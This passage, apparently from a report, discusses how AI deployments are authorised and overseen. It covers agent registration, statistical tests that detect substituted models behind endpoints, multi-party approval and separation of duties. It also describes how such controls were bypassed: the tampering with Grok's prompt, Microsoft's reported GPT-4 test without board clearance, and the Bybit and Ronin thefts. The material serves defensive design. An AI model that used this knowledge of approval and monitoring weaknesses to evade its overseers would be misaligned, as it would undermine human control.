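1. chooses a name for the agent, which joins the user's own identifier to form the agent's ID
2. records the agent's endpoint, made up of a device name, an internet address and a port number (which directs traffic to one program on the device)
3. creates keys for the agent and signs its ID together with its identity key
4. signs the ID again, together with the endpoint, the agent's connection key and the Provider's public keys
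5. sends all this to the Provider, with a list of the agents that this one may contact.

The Provider checks that no other agent has the same ID or endpoint, verifies the certificate and both signatures, stores the entry and adds its own signature. An agent that wants to contact the registered agent gets the entry from the Provider and verifies the signatures itself. In tests, registering an agent took about 36 seconds on the user's side, nearly all of it spent preparing keys, and 5.4 milliseconds on the Provider's.

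The link to the device is weaker than attestation. The user signs a statement that the agent runs on a certain device at a certain address, but no chip confirms it. Avizheh and colleagues assume that an attacker who takes over an agent can copy it and its keys to other devices. The entry also has no hash of the model, so a user could replace the model behind a registered agent without changing the entry.

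MAGIQ also limits how much an agent can do once it has permission. For a budget of 100 messages, software starts with a secret value and hashes it 100 times in a row. The user signs the final result. With each message, the agent reveals the value one step further back, and the recipient hashes it once to check that it produces the previous one. After 100 messages, no values are left. This lets the recipient enforce the limit without asking the Provider each time.

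The paper includes a security proof in the universal composability framework. The proof describes an imaginary version of the system in which a perfectly honest party carries out every task, then shows that no attacker can tell the real protocol from the imaginary one. It covers registration, permission to make contact, and sessions between two or more agents. It allows for an attacker who controls the network, has a quantum computer and has corrupted some agents before they start communicating. Under these conditions, an agent can't forge another's messages, exceed its message budget with an honest partner or contact agents without permission.

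The proof also assumes that users and the certificate authority are trustworthy, that the Provider follows the protocol, and that everyone has access to a reliable clock. Because it treats both the user and the Provider as honest during registration, it doesn't cover a Provider that invents or omits entries, or a user who registers an agent to commit fraud. In the fraud case, the signatures would at least let an investigator connect the agent's messages to that user.

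### Testing which model is answering

Most of these guarantees are lost when an endpoint offers no attestation. A company that sells access to somebody else's model can save money by serving a cheaper one, or by *quantising* the model (storing its parameters with less precision). Customers see only the model's text, and because that text is generated partly at random, two copies of the same model can answer the same question differently. One odd answer therefore doesn't prove a substitution, so auditors collect many answers and compare them with those from a reference copy of the model. They judge a test by its *power*, the probability that it detects a real substitution, and by its false-alarm rate.

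Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked models to continue snippets from Wikipedia in five languages. They measured how similar two answers to the same prompt were by counting the positions where both had the same token (a word or part of a word). They then calculated a distance:

distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

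If the same model produced both sets, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. In summer 2024 the team tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and flagged 11 because their answers differed from those of Meta's published weights. A cheaper model, a software error or a hidden watermark could cause such a difference.

This test sends the same prompts repeatedly, so a dishonest provider could recognise it and pass those requests to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send prompts from real conversations, each only once. For each prompt, they generate 100 answers with their own copy of the genuine model. They score these and the endpoint's answer by how predictable the tokens are to that model, then see where the endpoint's answer ranks among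 the 100. If the endpoint runs the same model, its ranks are spread evenly across the prompts, whereas a substitute's ranks tend to cluster.

Their test detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules much more reliably than it detected quantisation. It was also less sensitive to formatting than the similarity test. On one commercial endpoint for the Mistral model, the similarity test flagged a mismatch every time because the provider left out the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

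Honest providers differ in other ways too. They choose how random the answers should be, discourage repetition or add a default system prompt, often without telling anyone. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test meant to distinguish these choices from model substitution. For each answer, the test adds up how much less likely the tokens were than expected under the claimed model, then divides the total by its standard deviation to get a score. It adjusts the model's assumed randomness until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, which removes most of the effect of a provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, 200 genuine answers would include 0.27 of these on average. Real scores don't, so the test sets its threshold by trying 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

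| Test | Requests to the endpoint | Power | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 (25 prompts, 10 answers each) | Median of 77% against quantised and watermarked versions | Set at 5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 (one per prompt) | 39–64% against 4-bit versions and 5–13% against 8-bit ones, averaged over every share of substituted requests from none to all | Set at 5% |
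| *API-TAIL* | 200 (one per prompt) | Median of 99% over 16 settings when one request in ten goes to a substitute | At most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because each team set itself a different task. *API-TAIL* compares the new test with adapted versions of the two older ones, recalibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings. The adapted versions never caught a substitution when 10% of requests went to the substitute. The team that designed the new test ran this comparison, so it needs independent confirmation. The new test also did poorly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, of the same size and running on the developer's own platform. In longer answers with default settings, it caught none of these substitutions when 10% of requests went to the substitute, and only 7% when a quarter did. This is a serious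 weakness for a register, since an operator that updates its model and forgets to update the entry produces this kind of mismatch.

A failed test is a reason to investigate but rarely enough to justify a penalty. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 endpoints, 20 of which do not match their entries, using a test with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The test flags 18 of the mismatched endpoints and 49 that do match. Repeating it on those 67 would help if the false alarms were due to chance, but an honest provider with unusual settings might fail every time.

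The evidence on unofficial resellers is more worrying. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 services that resold access to well-known models without documenting where they got it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 endpoints, eight models on each of three popular services, using a fingerprinting tool that sends specially written prompts and finds the known model whose answers are closest. Eleven of the endpoints (46%) matched the wrong model. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

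To check the tool, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three running the stated model and three running a substitute. The tool wrongly flagged an endpoint running the stated model in 3% of trials and missed a substitute in 5%. Errors at that rate would not explain eleven mismatches out of 24, but cost-cutting does not easily explain some of them either. In four, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer. The three services were chosen partly for their popularity, so the result can't be extended to the other 14.

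A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same service either. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own endpoint. The team could not establish why. A register entry that named only the model would have been accurate for all three, as far as the fingerprint could show, but a hospital relying on it would not have learned that the resellers' versions performed worse.

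For models with secret weights, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could use the developer's official endpoint as the reference. That doesn't help when the official endpoint is itself in doubt, as it would be at Larkfield. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an endpoint with its own earlier answers, which can reveal a change but not whether the endpoint originally matched its entry. Larkfield's auditor could solve this by running the approved files on the day the approvers sign and keeping the answers. About 250 answers would be enough for one test of the kind Gao and colleagues designed. The auditor would need to keep the prompts secret and prepare a fresh set for each inspection, because Larkfield could recognise any prompt it had already received.

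## Single-party and multi-party authorisation

The bank's software can confirm that Larkfield's endpoint runs the files that the approvers signed. How much this should reassure the bank depends on how many people had to sign, whether any of them could have refused, and what they were looking at when they signed.

### From request to expiry

In *single-party authorisation*, one person or body can approve a deployment alone. Suppose Larkfield gives this power to its head of engineering. One of her engineers fills in the entry for the research service and sends it to her. She reads it and signs its hash, which approves the service until 31 December, and it starts that afternoon. This is quick, and after an accident everyone knows who approved the service. But she, or a thief who steals her signing key, can start any service without anyone else's approval.

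Under *multi-party authorisation*, approval takes effect only when several people or bodies have each consented. The same request might then go through these steps:

1. The engineer submits the complete entry, the reason for the request, the test results and a list of everything that differs from the last approved version.
2. Software gives the request a number and hashes the number and the entry together, so that every approver signs the same 64 characters.
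3. Each approver reads the request separately and either signs or refuses, giving a reason.
4. The approval takes effect when the last required signature arrives. If that takes more than five days, the request lapses.
5. The approval expires on 31 December, and the engineer has to start again from the first step.

If Larkfield closes the service in November, the register can mark the request number as used so that nobody can restart the service with September's signatures. The engineer who makes the request should not also approve it, because he has already decided in favour of it.

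The list of differences matters a lot because approvers can only judge what they see. For example, the same request could appear as "Routine update to LKF-0012" or as "forty researchers may now start training runs".

Shorter approval periods limit how long a mistake can last, but they create more work. The research service needs about four approvals a year if each lasts three months, and 52 if each lasts a week.

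Stopping a service should take fewer signatures than starting it. If suspending the research service took four signatures, it could keep running while dangerous until the fourth approver responded. Any one approver should therefore be able to suspend it, since a mistaken suspension would only set the researchers back a few days. The balance is different for a system that a hospital relies on, because a mistaken suspension could harm patients.

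### Quorums, required roles and vetoes

Under a quorum rule, any k of n named approvers must consent. If Larkfield requires three of its five approvers, the heads of engineering and security and the chief executive can start a service over the objections of the head of safety and the outside auditor. An engineer can also go to the three most agreeable approvers first. A quorum treats approvers as interchangeable, which suits a simple check that any competent colleague could make, such as whether an engineer needs access to a server.

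Approving a deployment takes different kinds of expertise, so Larkfield could instead require a signature from each of several roles. An extra signature from engineering would then not replace a missing one from safety. The disadvantage is that one absent person holds up the deployment.

A veto, like a required signature, lets one person stop a deployment, but under a veto the deployment goes ahead if that person does nothing. If Larkfield requires the auditor's signature, the service can't start while the auditor is on holiday, whereas if the auditor has seven days to veto it, the service starts on the eighth day unless the auditor objects.

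Tong reports in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* that OpenAI planned to have an advisory group send safety reports to its executives and board. The executives would make the decisions, and the board could reverse them. Under such a plan, a model may already be in use by the time the board considers it, unless the executives wait for the board.

Larkfield could also combine these rules, for example by requiring the head of safety, the auditor and any one of the other three.

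### The chance that attackers control enough approvers

Suppose attackers control each approver with probability p, whether through a stolen key, a bribe or a threat, and that each approver's case is independent of the others. The chance that they control at least k of n approvers is:

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. With five approvers and p = 0.02, the chance that attackers control exactly three is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.0077%. Adding the chances for four and five brings the total to 0.0078%. If p is instead the chance that each approver is available, the same formula gives the chance that enough approvers are available. The last column below assumes that chance is 90% for each approver.

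| Signatures required | Chance that attackers can approve a deployment | Chance that enough approvers are available |
|---|---|---|
| Sole approver | 2% | 90% |
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0078% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 59% |

A company that lets any one of five managers approve a deployment runs almost five times the risk of a company with a sole approver, because attackers have five people to try. Compared with having a sole approver, requiring three of the five to approve reduces the risk to less than 1/250 and also lets the company act more often.

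Requiring all five parties to approve causes long delays and makes sabotage easier. Attackers can block an urgent safety fix by controlling just one party, and the chance of that is 9.6%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, they would need to control three.

Requiring signatures from particular roles changes the figures. If Larkfield needs the heads of engineering, security and safety to sign, the chance that attackers control all three is 0.02³, or 0.0008%, but all three are available only 73% of the time. Giving each head a deputy who can sign instead raises availability to 97%. It also gives attackers two people to try in each role, so their chance rises to (1 − 0.98²)³, or about 0.0062%. That is close to the figure for a 3-of-5 quorum, and this arrangement also requires someone responsible for safety to look at every request.

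All these figures assume independence, which is often unrealistic. Suppose the five approvers read requests through the same software, and there is a 1% chance that attackers control it. The risk under the 3-of-5 rule then rises from 0.0078% to about 1%, and requiring a fourth or fifth signature would hardly reduce it. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or one person's power defeats several safeguards at once. A shared employer is another common cause, because one executive can pressure every approver.

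### Separate signatures and threshold signatures

Larkfield can collect approvals as separate signatures. Each approver has a signing key, and the register lists the five public keys and how many approvers must sign. The bank's software checks and counts the signatures. Anyone can see later who signed. When an approver leaves, the register's keeper has to replace that person's public key.

The alternative is a *threshold signature*, a single signature that any k of n approvers can produce together. It has one public key. Each approver holds a share of the matching secret key, and no one ever holds the whole key.

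In a small example of a 2-of-3 rule, the secret is 7, the height of the line y = 7 + 4x at x = 0. The three approvers hold the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Two points fix a line, so any two approvers have enough information to find the secret. A single point doesn't narrow down the secret, because lines through it can have any height at x = 0. A 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix.

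If two approvers pooled their shares, whoever did the calculation would learn the secret and could sign alone next time. Instead, each approver can do part of the calculation with their own share. The secret is twice the first share minus the second, or 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. Suppose signing a document means multiplying the secret by a number derived from that document, say 5, so the right answer is 35. The first approver sends 2 × 11 × 5 = 110 and the second sends −15 × 5 = −75. Software adds these to get 35 without needing to calculate the secret. With numbers this simple, an eavesdropper could work back from 110 to the share, so real schemes use enormous numbers and mask each contribution with a fresh random number.

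The approvers also need to create the shares together, since a computer that drew the line for them would know the secret. Each approver picks a random line and privately tells each of the others the height of that line at the other person's position. Everyone then adds up the heights they have, including the one from their own line. The totals lie on a new line that nobody has seen, and its height at x = 0 is the secret key.

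The bank then has only one signature to check. Larkfield can replace an approver by issuing new shares for the same key, as long as the approvers destroy enough of the old ones. But an ordinary threshold signature does not show which approvers took part, and an investigator would want their names, so separate signatures seem better for approving deployments. Threshold signatures are more useful for a key that is hard to replace, such as the register keeper's own key, which every customer's software must recognise.

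### What AI developers have said about their own controls

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended "two-party control" for every system that developers use to build, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and get it for a limited time. Anthropic compared this with vaults that open only when two people use their keys, and argued that even young AI companies without large resources could do it. Anthropic itself was still introducing the practice at the time.

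In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. Anthropic's report *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. It also lists limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which could slow a thief who had obtained both approvals.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes an internal service called AccessManager, which sends requests to the approvers named in a policy. Access to storage that contains model weights needs approval from more than one party, and permissions for sensitive resources expire. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* adds that changes to infrastructure also need several approvals.

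These controls cover access to weights and infrastructure, which is not quite the same as permission to run a particular service. At Larkfield they would obstruct the engineer who wants a private copy of the model, because he would need someone else's consent to get the weights. They might not stop a researcher who already has approved access from using it to open a second endpoint. The descriptions also come from the companies, and a company can describe an approval rule accurately even if its approvers never refuse a request.

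### The change to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things. In a statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3.15am Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

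xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

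If xAI's account is right, requiring more reviewers would not have helped, because whoever made the change could alter the live system without any review. An approval rule depends on software that blocks unapproved changes. xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders can examine the published prompts, but they still have to trust xAI that these are the ones running.

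### The Deployment Safety Board and Bing in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Microsoft said the board had already reviewed several frontier models. In principle this was stronger than most internal arrangements, because the approvers came from two companies.

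In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

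An earlier Business Standard report, *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, gives this some support. It cites the *Wall Street Journal* for the claim that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about adding a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 to Bing. But that claim is about the product's risks and does not confirm that Microsoft bypassed the board. Microsoft's statement about the board's reviews doesn't contradict the *New Yorker* account, since the board could have reviewed several models and still missed one test.

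If the report is accurate, the test was unauthorised under the companies' joint rules and undisclosed to the people using it. Microsoft could run the model without the board's approval, so that approval was advisory in practice. Such a board would have a real veto only if Microsoft needed something from it to start the service, such as a signature that Microsoft's servers checked.

### The Bybit theft

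Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept part of its customers' money in a "cold wallet", a store of funds with extra protection against online theft. At least three people had to approve each transfer from it. On 21 February 2025, all the required signers approved a transfer that let thieves take more than $1.4 billion from the wallet, including 401,347 units of the currency ether (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*).

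The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that Bybit was making a routine transfer to a "warm" wallet through software called Safe{Wallet}. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the attackers had changed the software to show the signers a legitimate transfer to the intended destination while they were approving something else. The malicious code targeted only Bybit's wallets, and the attackers worked during the normal hours of the developer whose access they were using, which helped them avoid detection.

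Investigators took a few days to establish this. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. The security firm Sygnia later found no breach of Bybit's own infrastructure, CTech reported. The attackers had instead taken over the computer of one developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software. All three signers relied on the same false display, so the attackers did not need to compromise each one separately.

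Bybit's signers approved the transfer using a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the signing keys. They could also have checked the transfer on this device, but according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they did not verify the full details there. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government.

Larkfield's approvers could fall for the same trick. Their screens might show an entry with standard filters while their devices signed the hash of an entry with none. Checking the hash on a separate device would help only if the approver knew what it should be, and nobody can tell by looking at "7c1e…90ab" whether the entry it came from has the filters. Each approver would need to get the entry and calculate its hash independently, preferably with software from a different supplier. Threshold signatures would not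 protect against this, because all the approvers would sign the same false entry.

### Laboratory tests of the four-eyes principle

The rule that at least two people must approve a decision is often called the four-eyes principle. Organisations commonly recommend it as a defence against corruption, but laboratory experiments show that it can increase corruption.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), 192 participants played a bribery game for ten rounds. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour, which earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the "public" 24. The public's losses fell on other participants or reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders.

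Some bribers faced one official and others faced two. The two officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, they learned each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange messages. If they disagreed even after that, there was no corrupt deal, so either official could veto one. If they had judged independently, adding a second official could only have reduced corruption.

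Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they shared it. Most initial disagreements between the officials about doing the favour still ended in a corrupt deal (73% with full bribes and 53% with shared ones). Schikora sorted the officials' messages into 132 statements. About 12% mentioned the harm to others, while 56% argued for ways to earn more from the briber.

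In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) also found more corruption among groups than among individuals in both China and Germany. Their data set, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2018) reached a more favourable result. They required two people to agree before paying a bribe, whereas Schikora had required two to accept one. The second person made no difference when participants played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten (2018) pointed out in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* that the two people could not communicate in this experiment, but could in the two that found more corruption.

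Horten tested that explanation in a student seminar paper with 177 participants. A firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and both had to accept for it to work. In one version, the officials could chat for 30 seconds first. Individual officials accepted 50% of the time without the chat and 52% with it, but the share of bribes that both officials accepted was 25% without the chat and 41% with it.

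If two officials each accept half of all bribes and decide independently, both will accept 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, exactly the rate among officials who couldn't talk. Officials who could chat each accepted 52% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have accepted 0.52 × 0.52 = 27% of the time, but the observed rate was 41%. Talking barely changed how willing each official was, but it made their choices match more often. The quorum formula fails in the same way when approvers influence each other. Horten's result is only suggestive, because the participants played for snacks and the same people made several of the decisions.

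These experiments also all gave the participants a direct reason to cheat. Larkfield's approvers wouldn't normally receive bribes, but they might have shares or bonuses that depend on a launch, and talking among themselves could then make them more determined to go ahead. The results are much weaker evidence about approvers who simply want to catch mistakes.

Larkfield could have its approvers record a decision before they discuss a request. Schikora's officials did this, but many changed their minds afterwards. An approver who switches from refusal to consent should therefore have to explain why in writing, and the auditor should see both decisions. The experiments did not test this rule.

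### When approvals become routine

An approver who receives hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless, may stop reading them. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* uses six examples, including the four-eyes principle, to illustrate the criticism that some anti-corruption measures are costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

A second approver can also make the first one less careful. Suppose a sole approver catches 80% of dangerous requests. Two equally careful approvers, working independently, would catch 1 − 0.2² = 96%. If each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only half, together they catch 1 − 0.5² = 75%, which is less than the sole approver caught. Two approvers catch more than one only if each still catches at least 56%.

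Larkfield can reduce the number of requests by grouping endpoints into classes. If every endpoint had its own entry, there would be 624 changes a year, and three approvers who each spent half an hour on every change would need 936 hours. Grouping leaves 52 changes, which would take them 78 hours. Even if each approver spent an hour on every request, they would need only a sixth of the original time. Tired people tend to choose the default option, so a request that nobody answers should expire unapproved.

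The evidence for giving approvers conflicting goals is stronger than for most remedies. A major European bank rewarded loan officers for lending more and made risk managers responsible for limiting risk. The risk managers had to approve any mortgage above a certain risk threshold, which changed during the period studied. An analysis of 75,000 applications from 2008 to 2011 compared loans on either side of the threshold and found that the risk managers' involvement reduced default rates by more than half. This result does not show how many sound loans they turned down, and mortgage defaults are easier to measure than harm from an AI system. But it suggests that a head of safety whose bonus depends on avoiding incidents would be a more useful second approver than another manager with a launch target.

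A waiting period would help against deception. If a service could not start until 24 hours after the last signature, the auditor would have time to compare the signed entry with the request, and any approver could still withdraw consent. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route, preferably with an approval that expires within a day or two.

Larkfield could also test its approvers' attention by planting faulty requests, such as an entry that claims standard filters for files that contain none. It would set its servers to ignore any approval of these requests. Ten a year would give only a rough measure of attention, but an approver who signed eight of them would clearly not be reading the requests.

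## Separation of duties when one organisation holds all the keys

A planted request tests whether Larkfield's approvers read what they sign, but not whether somebody could bypass them, for example by resetting their accounts and signing in their names. The usual protection against this is *separation of duties*, dividing a task so that no one person can both carry it out and conceal it. Banks and armies practised it long before computers, sometimes calling it the "two-man rule".

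### From two keys to a definition

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure computers. One, which they credited to Roger Needham, is that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys. They gave bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples. They argued that once the keys are separated, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can defeat the lock. At Bybit, a single false display defeated it. Bybit would have been helped more by another of the eight principles, that users should depend on as little shared machinery as possible.

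In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson named separation of duties as one of two main defences against fraud and error in business computing. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) quotes their reason, which is that a computer normally has no sensors to observe the outside world and so can't check that its records are true. If different people order goods, confirm the delivery and pay the supplier, one person's false record is likely to conflict with someone else's true one. The same reasoning applies to Larkfield's register. If the engineer who writes "standard filters" in an entry also confirms that the filters are there, the entry has had no independent check.

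Li and colleagues turned the idea into a definition that software can check. A policy specifies the n permissions a sensitive task needs and the smallest number of people, k, who must cooperate to complete it. The company meets the policy if no group of k − 1 people together holds all n permissions.

Their example is a company that buys goods in four steps, which are ordering, checking the invoice, confirming delivery and paying. Its policy is that at least three people take part in each purchase. Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, so she can confirm deliveries and pay. Bob works in accounting and in quality control, so he can check invoices and place orders. Neither can complete a purchase alone, but together they hold all four permissions, which breaks the policy. An inspector who looked at one employee at a time would miss this.

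Checking every combination can take a very long time. In a company with 200 employees and k = 3, software can easily check all 19,900 pairs. With k = 6 there are about 2.5 billion groups of five, and with k = 11 about 22 quadrillion groups of ten. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is *coNP-complete*. Anyone can quickly prove a breach by naming the people involved, but no known method can always quickly prove that there is no breach, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for a newer way of granting permissions. They also found a method much faster than trying every combination, although some realistic rules about incompatible attributes pushed it close to its worst case.

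Companies often avoid the calculation by declaring certain roles incompatible, for example by barring anyone from working in both finance and the warehouse. Software can quickly check whether one person's roles comply. But somebody still has to establish that the list of incompatible roles is long enough to guarantee that the policy holds, whoever the company hires. Li and colleagues showed that checking this is coNP-complete too, even when the policy only forbids any one person from holding every permission.

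These results shouldn't worry Larkfield much. The time needed grows steeply only with k, and few companies require more than three or four people to cooperate. Larkfield has a handful of roles, and standard solving software handles many larger cases well. The gaps that matter in practice are easier to understand.

### Five duties at Larkfield

Larkfield could divide the work of approving a service as follows.

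| Duty | Who does it | What this person must not also do | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting | The engineer who wants the service | Review or sign | He approves his own project |
| Reviewing | A security engineer from another team | Write the entry | She confirms her own mistakes, or her own lies |
| Signing | The heads of engineering, security and safety | Administer accounts | One head supplies the other two signatures |
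| Keeping the log | A compliance officer | Request or sign | He approves a service and removes the evidence |
| Administering accounts | An IT administrator | Any of the other four | She acts in everyone's name |

With this division of duties, six people would have to collude to approve a false entry and hide the record: the engineer, the reviewer, the three heads and the compliance officer.

Job changes can reduce that number without anyone breaking a rule. Li and colleagues describe an employee who orders goods, gives up his permission to order, and then gets permission to pay. He never holds both permissions at once, yet he can pay for his own order. At Larkfield, an engineer might request a service on Monday and become acting head of engineering on Thursday. The software therefore has to record who did what on each request and block the same person from taking a second step. Stopping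 people from using two roles in the same session is not enough, because an employee can log out and log in again in the other role.

The definition also treats each account as a different person. If the engineer uses an AI agent to write the request, and the reviewer gives the review to another agent that the same engineer configured, the log would show two accounts even though one person had shaped both decisions. Larkfield should record who controls each agent and count that person once.

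### An administrator can become everyone else

Li and colleagues assume that holding one permission never gives a person another. This is reasonable for paying invoices but false for the IT administrator. She could reset the head of safety's login, register a new hardware key in the head's name and sign the request. She could do the same for the other two heads, and then for the compliance officer so that she could remove the record. Or she could make three of her own accounts approvers, or reduce the required number of signatures from three to one.

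If k people must approve a service and r people can together change the approvers, their keys or the rule, the number of people needed to authorise the service in practice is the smaller of k and r. For example, if a rule requires five signatures but one administrator can reset all five signers' accounts, that administrator can approve a service alone.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to find out whether a user can read a file, one has to ask whether he has access, then whether he can change the list of people with access, then whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. They described computers that arrange this authority as a tree, like a company's organisation chart, where anyone with authority over one branch can grant himself access to everything below it. They objected that nothing in such a system checks the people at the top.

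They suggested attaching a rule, called a *prescript*, to any change of permissions. The computer might record who made the change, delay it for a day, wait until a second person requests the same change, or wait for a signal from a named outsider, as police wait for a warrant. Each of these would suit account resets at Larkfield. If the head of safety loses her hardware key, two people from different departments could approve a new one, the software could notify all the other approvers, and the key could start working after 24 hours. She would be unable to approve anything for a day, but an administrator trying to impersonate her would need an accomplice and would have to go unnoticed for that day.

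The chief executive has no administrator account but can tell the administrator what to do and dismiss her if she refuses, a power that no list of permissions will include.

### Adding a common cause to the quorum formula

The quorum formula ignores common-cause failures, such as a reset of every account or an order from the approvers' boss. If c is the chance of such a failure, and P_k is the chance that attackers control at least k approvers by independent means, the total risk is:

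P = c + (1 − c) × P_k

The attackers succeed if the common cause occurs, and otherwise they still have their original chance of success. The table assumes five approvers who all work for Larkfield, each with a 2% chance of falling under the attackers' control. The last row adds an outside approver whose signature is always required and who also has a 2% chance of failing.

| Signatures required | No common cause | c = 0.1% | c = 1% |
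|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 employees | 0.38% | 0.48% | 1.38% |
| 3 of 5 employees | 0.0078% | 0.11% | 1.01% |
| 4 of 5 employees | 0.00008% | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| 3 of 5 employees and the outsider | 0.0002% | 0.002% | 0.02% |

Without a common cause, moving from two signatures to three reduces the risk by a factor of about 50. With c = 1%, it reduces the risk only from 1.38% to 1.01%. Adding the outsider multiplies the risk by 0.02, reducing it to about 0.02%.

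That improvement depends on the outsider being independent. Suppose a tenth of the common causes also affect her, perhaps because she reads requests through Larkfield's software. The risk would then be about 0.12%, six times as high. Larkfield would gain more by giving her a separate way to read the entry than by finding a more trustworthy outsider.

The calculation also assumes that Larkfield's servers won't start a service without her signature and that nobody at Larkfield can change this alone. Nobody has measured c for an AI company, so the 1% is only an illustration, but extra colleagues add little as long as c is much larger than P_k.

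Requiring an outsider's signature also causes delays. If she is available 90% of the time, enough approvers are available only 89% of the time, compared with 99% when any three of the five employees can approve. Larkfield could appoint two outside firms and accept a signature from either. That would raise availability to 98%, but it would also raise the risk to 0.04%.

### How one company came to control five of Ronin's nine keys

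Ronin is a blockchain network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which paid out only when at least five of nine validator computers had signed. If attackers had a 2% chance of taking over each validator independently, their chance of taking over at least five would be about one in 2.7 million.

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains how it came to control a fifth. In November 2021 so many people were playing that Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran a validator, to help distribute free transactions. The Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

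Attackers later tricked a Sky Mavis employee with a targeted message and used the employee's access to enter the company's systems. They took over its four validators and used the old permission to obtain the Axie DAO's signature. On 23 March 2022 they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, in two transactions. UPI (2022) reported that the FBI put the loss at $620 million and attributed the theft to the North Korean hackers known as the Lazarus Group and to a related group. The FBI later blamed the Lazarus Group for the Bybit theft too.

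Nobody noticed the theft for six days. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the company discovered it only after a user complained that he couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals.

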